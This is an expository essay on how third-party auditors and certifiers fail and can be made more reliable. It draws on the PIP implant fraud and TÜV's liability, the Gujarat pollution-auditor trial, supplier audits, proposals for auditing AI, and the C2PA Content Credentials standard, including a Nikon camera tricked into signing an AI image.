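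A public register of SOC 2 reports would make unreliable auditors easier to spot. It could list each report's auditor, the categories covered and the number of exceptions found, and leave out the sensitive details. Anyone could then notice a small firm that signs hundreds of reports a year and never reports an exception, much as Certificate Transparency lets outsiders catch careless certificate authorities.

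The AICPA is instead exploring a SOC Quality Center, whose participating firms could display a badge of quality. This might help buyers who will never read a report. Those buyers would depend on the AICPA to revoke the badges of bad auditors, including ones that pay it membership fees.

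## Medical device certification before and after the PIP implant scandal

A company can't legally sell breast implants in the European Union until a certifier has approved them, whereas a software company without a SOC 2 report can still sell to customers who don't ask for one. In EU law, these certifiers are called notified bodies, because a national government authorises each one and notifies the European Commission. Many are private firms, and the manufacturer chooses which one to hire.

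Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. For more than seven years, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel while TÜV kept certifying the company. Patients later sued TÜV, and the courts had to decide whether a certifier owes anything to people who rely on its certificate but never hired it.

### How an implant got its CE mark

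A manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that its product meets EU requirements. Medical devices have needed the mark since June 1998. Under the 1993 directive then in force, PIP had to get a notified body to approve its quality system, meaning its procedures for design, production and final inspection. The notified body then returned for periodic audits. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, the notified body also had to approve a design file, which named the gel inside the implant.

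Notified bodies mostly checked documents and procedures. The directive allowed them to make unannounced visits and carry out tests, but did not generally require them to.

The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, sets out the history of PIP's certification in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It also approved the design file for the silicone implants in March 2004. Auditors from a French company in TÜV's group carried out or took part in the audits.

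The French health products agency, then called Afssaps and now ANSM, could also inspect factories and suspend sales, and it collected reports of faulty devices. But TÜV did not send the agency its annual reports on PIP, according to ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020). From 2002 to 2008, the agency monitored PIP only through reports of faulty devices.

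### What government inspectors found at the same factory

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited PIP in May 2000, and French inspectors came in June 2001. ANSM's *Situation update on checking procedures* (2020) describes both visits. The count of TÜV's checks comes from Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors.

| Inspector | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
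| TÜV Rheinland | 13 checks, October 1997 to January 2010 | No breach of the regulations |
| FDA | May 2000 | Failure to follow good manufacturing practice |
| French agency | June 2001 | Several major faults, including weak control of raw materials |
| French agency | March 2010 | Unapproved gel |

The first two government visits took place before the fraud began, so neither inspector could have detected it. The FDA was also applying American rules and inspected PIP because of its saline implants. Still, both public inspectors found serious weaknesses in a quality system that TÜV had approved and would approve again. One factory can't show which system is safer overall, but in this case the inspectors PIP had not chosen were stricter.

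The FDA sent PIP a warning letter, but the French agency didn't know about it. When PIP described its American business to the agency in September 2001, it mentioned neither the inspection nor the letter. It said only that it had failed to get approval for its saline implants because its studies were unfinished. PIP had previously been able to sell them in the US by showing the FDA that they were equivalent to existing products, but the FDA had begun to require full approval before sale.

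American women largely avoided PIP's silicone implants because of a general ban rather than FDA inspections. The United States had barred silicone gel implants from every manufacturer since 1992, except for clinical studies and special cases.

The French inspectors concluded in 2001 that they could not guarantee the quality of PIP's products or the safety of the public. PIP had recalled one batch because it had mixed the gel's two components in the wrong proportions. The company promised improvements, and in December the agency declared every fault resolved. It planned to verify this at a later inspection but did not return for more than eight years.

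TÜV's approval also made the agency more lenient. In August 2001, the agency planned to suspend PIP's implants because the company washed them in a disinfectant whose manufacturer advised against this use. It dropped the plan after concluding that the process matched what PIP had submitted for its CE mark, a view TÜV confirmed. PIP then wrote that TÜV had never assessed the disinfectant as a potential risk.

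### How PIP hid the gel

PIP's design file specified a gel from Nusil, an American supplier. A criminal investigation found that PIP began using another gel in October 2002, the same month TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system. According to AFP's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), the substitute was a cheaper, industrial-grade silicone.

TÜV announced its audits in advance. PIP's employees removed the evidence before the auditors arrived, as Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* reported. PIP gave the auditors batch records and manufacturing instructions that described the approved gel. This is extreme decoupling, since PIP kept a complete set of procedures for a product it often didn't make.

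PIP also deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but did not invent purchases of Nusil gel to replace them. Its records therefore showed that it bought much less Nusil gel from 2002 onwards and none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 silicone implants.

An auditor could have compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made:

approved gel available for production = stock at start of year + purchases − stock at end of year

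If each implant held 300 grams of gel, an invented figure, the 20,000 implants would have needed six tonnes. With no purchases, all of it would have had to come from stock. An auditor could have asked to see the stock records, and a telephone call to Nusil would also have helped.

### How the fraud came out

Health professionals sent the French agency reports of six ruptured PIP implants in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. One surgeon emailed the agency in November 2008 about poor-quality implants from two manufacturers, which he did not name. He wrote again in October 2009 about 13 failed PIP implants and got a reply in March 2010.

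In November 2009, an expert who advised the agency forwarded a tip-off with photographs of containers of a raw material that did not come from Nusil. One label carried PIP's name and town. The agency summoned the company, found some of its answers inconsistent and sent inspectors in March 2010. One inspector told Le Quotidien du Médecin that he had found suspicious drums by chance on the second day.

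The agency suspended sales and use of the implants at the end of March. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March, and TÜV suspended its certificates once the fraud was known. In 2013, PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

ANSM defends the agency's timing by pointing out that, until 2009, reported ruptures of PIP implants were about as common as those of other brands. But health professionals reported many ruptures late. By the end of 2009, they had told the agency of 78, and they later reported another 85 that had already happened by then.

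But an internal report seen by the French news site Mediapart concluded that the agency could have withdrawn the implants in 2007 or 2008 if it had responded faster to the evidence it had.

### How many women were affected, and how badly

Estimates of the number of women with PIP implants range from 300,000 (Lincoln Daily News) to more than 400,000 in 68 countries (FDAnews). About 30,000 of the women were French, and more than 18,000 of them had implants removed by October 2018.

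It is harder to say how much more dangerous the gel made the implants. At the end of 2010, the reported rupture rate in France was 0.42% for PIP and between 0.01% and 0.14% for seven other brands. Publicity probably inflated PIP's figure, because doctors and patients were by then looking for broken PIP implants. But these rates counted only reported ruptures. Six surgeons who re-examined some of their patients found rupture rates between 0.4% and 11%. This range suggests that quality varied a great deal, although some of the patient groups were small.

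The gel irritated tissue in tests on rabbits, and its composition varied from batch to batch. Tests for genetic damage were negative or inconclusive, and French cancer experts found no evidence that PIP implants carried a higher cancer risk than other implants.

A British expert group studied 240,000 implants of various makes and the detailed findings from 5,600 removal operations, according to the UK government. It concluded that the silicone in PIP implants posed no long-term risk to health. But it found that PIP implants were significantly more likely to rupture than other implants, according to the Health Foundation's *PIP breast implant scandal*.

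Many women had surgery to remove implants that had not failed. The French agency reviewed 501 preventive removals and, in 467 of them, found no fault in the implant and no complication in the patient. Recommending removal was still reasonable, because nobody could tell which batches were bad. Much of the harm therefore came from uncertainty about what the implants contained, which certification should have prevented.

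### Whether the certifier owed patients anything

Surgeons had relied on TÜV's work. In DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013), Mario Ceravolo, of an Italian association of aesthetic doctors, complained that they had been "tricked by a product that carried the CE label". In November 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in a case brought by about 1,600 women and several distributors. An appeal court reversed the decision in July 2015.

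TÜV's main defence is that PIP deceived it too. The French criminal courts agreed, and convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV as well as the patients. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. But the victim of a fraud may also have been careless, and whether verifying procedures was enough depends on what EU law required of a notified body.

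In February 2017, after a patient named Elisabeth Schmitt sued TÜV, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. Mezher (2017) pointed out in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the ruling did not decide whether TÜV was liable.

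Under the ruling, TÜV had no general duty to read PIP's purchase records, which held the best evidence against the company. The Cour de cassation dealt with this in October 2018, when it overturned the 2015 decision and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court reasoned that TÜV should have investigated further because TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records.

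This reasoning could reward certifiers for checking less, because an auditor who never opens the purchase records can't be faulted for missing something in them. That risk is smaller than it seems, because an auditor who skipped a standard check to avoid liability would have had to explain why. TÜV's own auditors told criminal investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

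TÜV also argued that the comparison was much harder than the judges assumed. PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil products, and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to separate out the right gel and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This is a fair objection to expecting auditors to notice a modest shortfall, but it is weak for 2004, when PIP bought none of the main ingredient of a product it was making by the thousand.

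TÜV also argued that notified bodies worked to private ISO standards, including ISO/IEC 17021 for certifiers and ISO 13485 for makers of medical devices, and that these required only periodic audits and sampling unless there were signs of trouble. ISO 13485 is a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations that develop or use AI. The Cour de cassation rejected TÜV's appeal on this point without discussing the standards. Evidently, a certifier can't count on such standards to protect it if it overlooks an obvious anomaly.

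In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable in another group of cases. It admitted 13,456 claims and turned away 6,205 because the documents did not show that the claimants had received the certified model, according to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, which would come to about €40 million. That May, the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable in the case sent to it, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

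Some awards were higher. A group of 13 women won an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. But it overturned the damages in the large Aix case because the appeal judges had contradicted themselves. They had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the judges themselves found that TÜV should have noticed the missing gel at an audit in November 2004. The court sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon.

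A woman who received an implant in 2003 might have been given the unapproved gel, and an auditor who discovered the fraud in November 2004 would have been too late to prevent her operation.

The Cour de cassation ruled again on PIP cases on 31 January and 5 June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's summary in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

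Liability makes a certifier answerable to patients, who neither choose nor pay it. That could offset some of the pressure to please manufacturers, and it gives patients a stronger remedy than any that website visitors had against TRUSTe. But it works slowly, and French courts were still ruling on TÜV's responsibility 14 years after inspectors found the drums. Many claimants had also failed because they could not prove which implant they had.

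### Whether surprise inspections would have worked

The French authorities and the French courts disagree about whether a surprise visit would have exposed PIP. In its summary report, ANSM saw no obvious reason to think so, because the fraud was so elaborate. The appeal judges in Aix thought one would necessarily have revealed the other gel, since PIP's employees hid it only when they knew auditors were coming. The Cour de cassation let that reasoning stand.

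The judges had better evidence because they drew on the criminal investigation, while the report relied on official archives and quotations from official documents. The agency also had an interest in the answer, because it had not inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010. But "necessarily" is too strong, because the inspector who found the drums in 2010 did so by chance.

Surprise visits don't each have to be very reliable if they are frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that each visit had an independent 30% chance of discovering the gel. Seven yearly visits would then have had about a 92% chance of discovering it (1 − 0.7^7). Announced visits would have added little, however many there were, as long as PIP had time to move the drums.

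After the scandal, the French authorities recommended surprise inspections. For the riskiest devices, they wanted these every year, with samples taken for testing. They also wanted inspectors to compare raw materials with finished products and check what the materials cost, because an unusually cheap ingredient may be inferior. They proposed that every doctor who reported a fault should get a response. These changes are sensible, and most correspond to a specific failure in the PIP case.

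The European Commission adopted a recommendation on how notified bodies should assess products and quality systems and carry out unannounced audits. The Commission acknowledged that there was no established practice for these audits, although the 1993 directive had always allowed them. The recommendation wasn't binding, but it gave national authorities a standard for judging notified bodies.

According to Mezher, the PIP case also heavily influenced the EU's wider revision of its device laws. For devices such as implants, that revision produced the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, whereas each country had to write the old directive into its own law.

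Better detection of fraud can't fix every weakness in device approval. *Scandale des implants* (Wery, 2018) describes how a consortium of 250 journalists from 59 European media outlets published worrying findings in late 2018 about heart, knee and hip implants as well as breast implants. A device built exactly to its design file can still harm patients if the design is bad, and surprise audits and purchase records won't reveal this. For that reason, the French authorities also wanted implant manufacturers to run real clinical trials before getting a CE mark, and independent European experts to evaluate the results.

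## An experiment in Gujarat on who chooses and pays the auditor

The certifier PIP chose was more lenient than government inspectors, but PIP was a single case. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. They studied 473 factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, comparing those that hired their own pollution auditors with those that had to accept a randomly assigned one.

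### How the audits worked before the trial

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control pollution. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

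Each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the price, although the Board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

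### What the researchers changed

In 2009 the researchers and the Board randomly assigned 233 of the factories to new rules for two years. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit, and rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

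Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some factories that had hired their own auditors, without telling those auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the second team found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as this table shows.

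| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Second team's readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers, by lot | 39% | 14% |

A reading just under the limit is a convenient one to invent, because it keeps the factory legal without making it look suspiciously clean.

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories reported about 84.5% of readings as within the limit, compared with 55.7% for the second team. Duflo and colleagues treat this gap of 28.8 percentage points as the rate of false compliance. Among assigned auditors, the gap was 23.4 points (81%) smaller.

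Most of the gap probably came from the auditors. Factories knew when the auditors were coming but not when the second team was, so they could have run their filters only on audit days, much as PIP hid its drums. An honest auditor's reading would then also have been too low. But factories with assigned auditors had the same advance notice, and the gap nearly disappeared there.

The improvement also didn't depend on finding more honest firms. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The assigned factories were, if anything, slightly cleaner by then, so the same firms were evidently more honest when they were assigned.

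### Why the dirtiest factories cleaned up

In the final survey, Duflo and colleagues found that average pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the overall fall in emissions at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

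The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group contributed a lot to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.114 standard deviations. They preferred the larger figure because the very dirty factories had long records of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

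The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from factories far above it. A factory that goes from twelve times the limit to seven, for example, pollutes much less but still breaks the law.

The Board's penalties explain this pattern. An honest audit put a very dirty factory at risk of being shut down, but posed little risk to one slightly over the limit. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's utilities, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. In the year before the trial, the Board cut off utilities at about a tenth of the factories.

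The Board had paid little attention to audit reports because it assumed they were false. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, complaining that the Board did nothing with the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told the Board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). The order applied to both groups of factories, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may have made an honest report more threatening to factories.

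Factories seem to have cleaned up mainly because they expected penalties. A companion article, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that factories with assigned auditors were 6 percentage points more likely to suffer a costly penalty, a difference that could be due to chance. If the Board had never punished anyone, more accurate audits would probably have improved its records without reducing river pollution.

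### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the reformed group got all of the changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a common pool, for instance, might not have worked without the rechecks. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The parts also depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work even when somebody rechecks the readings. An auditor who is paid a higher fee can still invent readings or take a bribe from the factory if nobody rechecks the work.

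There are some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution rose by 0.257 standard deviations when accuracy bonuses began, although it had been falling at those factories during the first year. This suggests the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that, among factories that hired their own auditors, auditors became more accurate after the second team rechecked one of their clients.

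The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that the second team might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random statewide in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed fee for the audit. J-PAL doesn't report whether audits have stayed accurate since then, or whether the rechecks and bonuses continued.

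India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and list audits commissioned by the audited company among an auditor's tasks. Enforcement may also be a problem. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that almost a fifth of posts at India's central pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025.

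### What 16,795 supplier audits add

The Gujarat researchers could not vary who was on each audit team. Some evidence on team composition comes from factories that supply global brands, where auditors check for problems such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. The factory had locked emergency exits and barred windows.

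*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries. One large audit firm carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009 and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Difference between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
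| All-female team, instead of all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 7% more |
| Most-trained member has taken one more course | 2% more |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, but each additional year added less, and the published coefficients imply that the gain stopped after about nine years. Postgraduate degrees made no detectable difference. Who paid the auditor was therefore only one of several influences, and using a mixed team instead of an all-male one was associated with almost as large a difference.

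This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's, partly because nobody rechecked the factories to find the true number of violations. A team that records more violations may be more thorough, or just fussier.

Second, nobody randomly assigned who would pay. Short and colleagues compared each supplier with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between suppliers, such as location. But a buyer might start charging a supplier for audits once it trusts the supplier more, and by then the supplier might have fewer violations. Interviewees told the researchers that buyers didn't decide this way, and that the audit firm staffed its teams mainly by language and availability. That makes the results more believable, but the researchers still recommended randomised experiments to rule out hidden differences.

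The 8% also isn't directly comparable to Gujarat's 81%. The supplier study counted all recorded violations, while the Gujarat figure covers only false reports of compliance, and the Gujarat reform changed much more than who paid the auditor.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors can reply that they depend on their reputation more than on any one client. Reports that nobody believes are worthless to the companies that buy them, so a firm that lies for one client risks losing the others.

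The companion article on Gujarat tested this on 17 audit firms. The second team had rechecked these firms' work at factories that chose their own auditors. Fifteen of the firms under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. But a few were accurate, and they stayed in business even though most customers wanted a favourable report.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to reassure the regulator. Factories that hired an audit firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 22% fewer costly penalties than those that hired one at the 25th. The more accurate firm also earned about 12% more per audit, though that difference isn't statistically significant. These findings are suggestive at best because they cover only 17 audit firms.

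The reputation argument is partly right, but in Gujarat reputation supported only a small niche of honest auditors, and the rest of the market was corrupt. Dirty factories could still look for a firm known to be lenient. Even the niche depended on the regulator being able to recognise good auditors, which the head of the Board said it could do. Customers who only check that a SOC 2 report exists do not reward its auditor for accuracy.

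Conflicts of interest seem to affect even credit ratings, where a few famous firms dominate the market and reputation ought to work better. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first had more business at stake.

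### What would carry over to software and AI

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for auditing AI, cites the Gujarat trial as evidence that companies should not choose or pay their auditors directly. That is a reasonable lesson, but the paper credits the improvement to the common pool of money and leaves out the rechecks and bonuses, which may be the hardest parts to copy.

Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants to measure, and each pollutant had a standard measurement method and a legal limit. A lenient auditor therefore had to report a false number, which a second team could catch. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is safe, so a lenient AI auditor could choose easy tests and report the results truthfully. A second team that repeated those tests would get the same results.

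Clients can influence the choice of tests too. *Outsider Oversight* describes how Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring software, helped frame the questions its auditors asked. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends defining the scope and goals of an AI audit as precisely as possible. This would make the audit easier to recheck, but someone other than the client would have to define the scope and goals.

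Rechecking could work for narrower claims. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave dangerous instructions in response to 1% of 1,000 test prompts. A second team draws another 1,000 prompts from the same pool, scores the answers the same way and finds 3%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 times, so somebody should investigate the first audit. But the company would have to give both teams the same version of the model, and the recheck would not test for dangers missing from the pool.

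An overseer could test software security auditors by giving them a system with known flaws, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their insecure shop. Nobody would have to agree on how safe a real company is.

Assigning auditors at random also requires enough qualified firms that can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, many of them auditing similar textile plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would probably suit AI companies better.

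Even an assigned auditor may want other work from the client. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommender systems if it also audited the company's accounts. Gujarat's auditors had a similar conflict because they also sold environmental consulting, which factories in both groups remained free to buy. Their reports still became more accurate, so such conflicts don't necessarily stop a reform from working. But these auditors knew that a second team might arrive within days to check their work. An AI auditor with a guaranteed fee and no such check might do less work.

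## Content Credentials, a consortium standard for the origin of media

Content Credentials are a standard format for recording where a piece of media came from. A viewer who wants to know the origin of a news photograph depends on whatever record somebody made at the time, because nobody can retake the photograph the way a second team in Gujarat could return to a factory and measure its pollution again. An industry consortium, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the standard. Its members include camera makers, broadcasters, AI companies and social media platforms.

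A file's provenance is what produced it and what people did to it afterwards. A camera can attach a record of this to a photograph, and an AI company can attach one to a generated video. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that software reading the record only retrieves what the maker put there and checks that nobody has changed it since, and doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI.

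### One photograph and its records

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a set of statements called assertions, which might include its model, the time and the place. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions and lets companies add their own. Two are compulsory: a list of what the tool did to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the image, of the kind that certificate logs use.

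The camera then combines the assertions into a claim and signs it. In outline, with H as the hash function:

binding = H(image)

claim = H(binding), H(actions), H(other assertions)

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

If someone retouches the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the binding. If they rewrite the binding and the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid, and they can't make a new one without the camera's private key. Like a website, the camera also supplies a certificate so that a viewer can check whose key it was.

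If the camera is online, it can get a signed timestamp from an outside service. Otherwise somebody has to add one before the certificate expires, or the record will stop being valid.

Next, a newspaper's picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard checks the camera's record and saves the result, then writes a second record with a new hash, a new signature and a list of the edits. The new record includes the camera's record as an "ingredient". If the editor had merged two photographs or prompted an AI model, those inputs could also appear as ingredients.

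The editing software signs the second record, because the consortium now lets only tools sign the main record. The newspaper needs a separate certificate under a companion specification to add its own name. IPTC says the certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year.

A reader can upload the published picture to a free website that checks the hash and signatures and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the possible results. "Valid" means the record and the image are intact, but the signer may be unknown, while "trusted" means the signer is also on the official trust list. The site may also find no credentials. A "valid" result alone is weak evidence, because a forger can sign a fake with a certificate from an issuer he set up.

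### What the check can't prove

A picture with a trusted record can still mislead. The photographer may have staged the scene, or someone may have added a caption that puts a flood in the wrong country. C2PA acknowledges that credentials don't establish whether the recorded information is true. But unlike a P3P declaration, a credential has a signature that identifies the tool that made the record.

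The camera may also have photographed a fake picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this with a 3D check meant to distinguish a real subject from a flat display, but a staged scene, such as an actor pretending to be injured, would still pass.

Missing credentials prove even less, because many cameras never create them and websites often delete them. C2PA still advises people to treat content without credentials cautiously, and IPTC hopes their absence will eventually be a warning sign in itself.

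At present, a missing record could instead make it less likely that an image came from AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 real photographs and 100 AI images circulate online. Only 2% of the photographs still have a record when they reach a viewer, but 30% of the AI images do, because large AI companies attach records automatically. That leaves 882 photographs and 70 AI images without a record. About 7% of these are from AI, compared with 10% of all the images.

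A missing record will be a useful warning sign only if most authentic photographs carry a record and keep it. Until then, the warning will apply mostly to photographs taken by ordinary people with ordinary cameras, and a careful forger can still choose a generator that adds no record.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Social media platforms routinely resize and compress images, which can remove the record or stop its hash from matching the image. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online database and use the image to find it.

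A watermark is an identifier in the picture that software can read but people can't normally see. A fingerprint is a value that software calculates from what the picture looks like. Unlike a hash, it stays similar when the picture is slightly altered. C2PA uses the term "Durable Content Credentials" for an embedded record combined with these two methods.

| Method | Where the link to the record is | Can survive a screenshot | Main weakness |
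|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded record | In the file | No | Websites delete it |
| Watermark | Hidden in the picture | Yes | Attackers may remove or fake it |
| Fingerprint | In a database, for comparison with the picture | Yes | Matches are approximate |

C2PA recommends that a person review any record found through a fingerprint, since the software may have matched the wrong picture.

According to IPTC, anyone who knows how a watermark works can learn to remove it, so the method behind a strong watermark has to stay secret. Adobe published the method behind its TrustMark watermark, so TrustMark protects only against accidental loss. Google keeps the method behind its SynthID watermark secret and uses SynthID alongside C2PA records on images from its Gemini model. OpenAI has announced that it will adopt SynthID too.

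Content Credentials is an open standard, but it depends on closed commercial products to make its records last. Under the specification, software that checks credentials must query the service behind every registered watermark, which gets harder as companies add more watermarks. Someone also has to pay for the databases.

### Adoption since 2021

C2PA dates its founding to February 2021, when Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic announced it. It released its first full specification in January 2022. Sony joined the steering committee that March, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024. TikTok, already an ordinary member, joined the committee in July 2026.

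In 2021, Nikon became the first camera maker to join the consortium. Leica, Canon and Sony have also released cameras that can sign pictures, and by December 2026 Sony was offering its service to individual photographers as well as news organisations. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to what their AI tools produce. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* described a trial by the British government on its own material.

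The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits AI transparency rules with speeding up adoption of Content Credentials, though the initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the standard, says it would have done the work anyway. A company facing questions about deepfakes can point to its membership, even though joining doesn't oblige it to show credentials to its users.

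C2PA required so little at first that, unlike the schemes Bernstein and Cashore described, it had little to relax to attract reluctant firms. It began checking products only after most of the large companies had joined.

### The conformance programme and the official trust list

C2PA launched its conformance programme on 4 June 2025. The programme covers tools that create credentials, tools that read them, and the certificate authorities that issue the signing certificates. An applicant signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies evidence that its product follows the specification and meets published security requirements. Products that pass go on a public list.

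As of 14 May 2026, the date of the latest count in C2PA's guidance, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Companies can still declare that an unchecked product meets the standard, but C2PA advises buyers to ask for a demonstration if they do.

The programme started with two security levels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one. The certificate authority writes the level into the product's certificate, so a viewer's software can take it into account.

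C2PA describes a pass as an independent signal, but the companies that run the consortium also sell many of the products it assesses. One of the three co-chairs of the task force that built the programme works for Google. This doesn't show that Google was assessed leniently, and the requirements are public. But C2PA's list would be more convincing if outsiders with no stake in the result regularly tried to fool the listed products and published what they found.

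C2PA also replaced the list of certificates that its checking website accepts. Early products had relied on an interim trust list. Under C2PA's timetable, that list took no new entries or updates after 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it work until they expire. Pictures signed while those certificates were valid will always count as valid under the old rules, but the website distinguishes them from pictures signed under the new rules.

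Dropping the old certificates at once would have punished people who bought expensive cameras early. But viewers now have to understand that some trusted pictures come from tools nobody assessed under the new programme.

### How a Nikon camera signed an AI image

Nikon launched its signing service for the Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. The service lasted about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

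Horshack used the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one. For the first picture, he selected a file on the memory card that had been taken with another camera, one that could not sign pictures. He took the second with the lens cap on, so it was black. The camera blended them and signed the result as its own, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking website accepted it. He later did the same with an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

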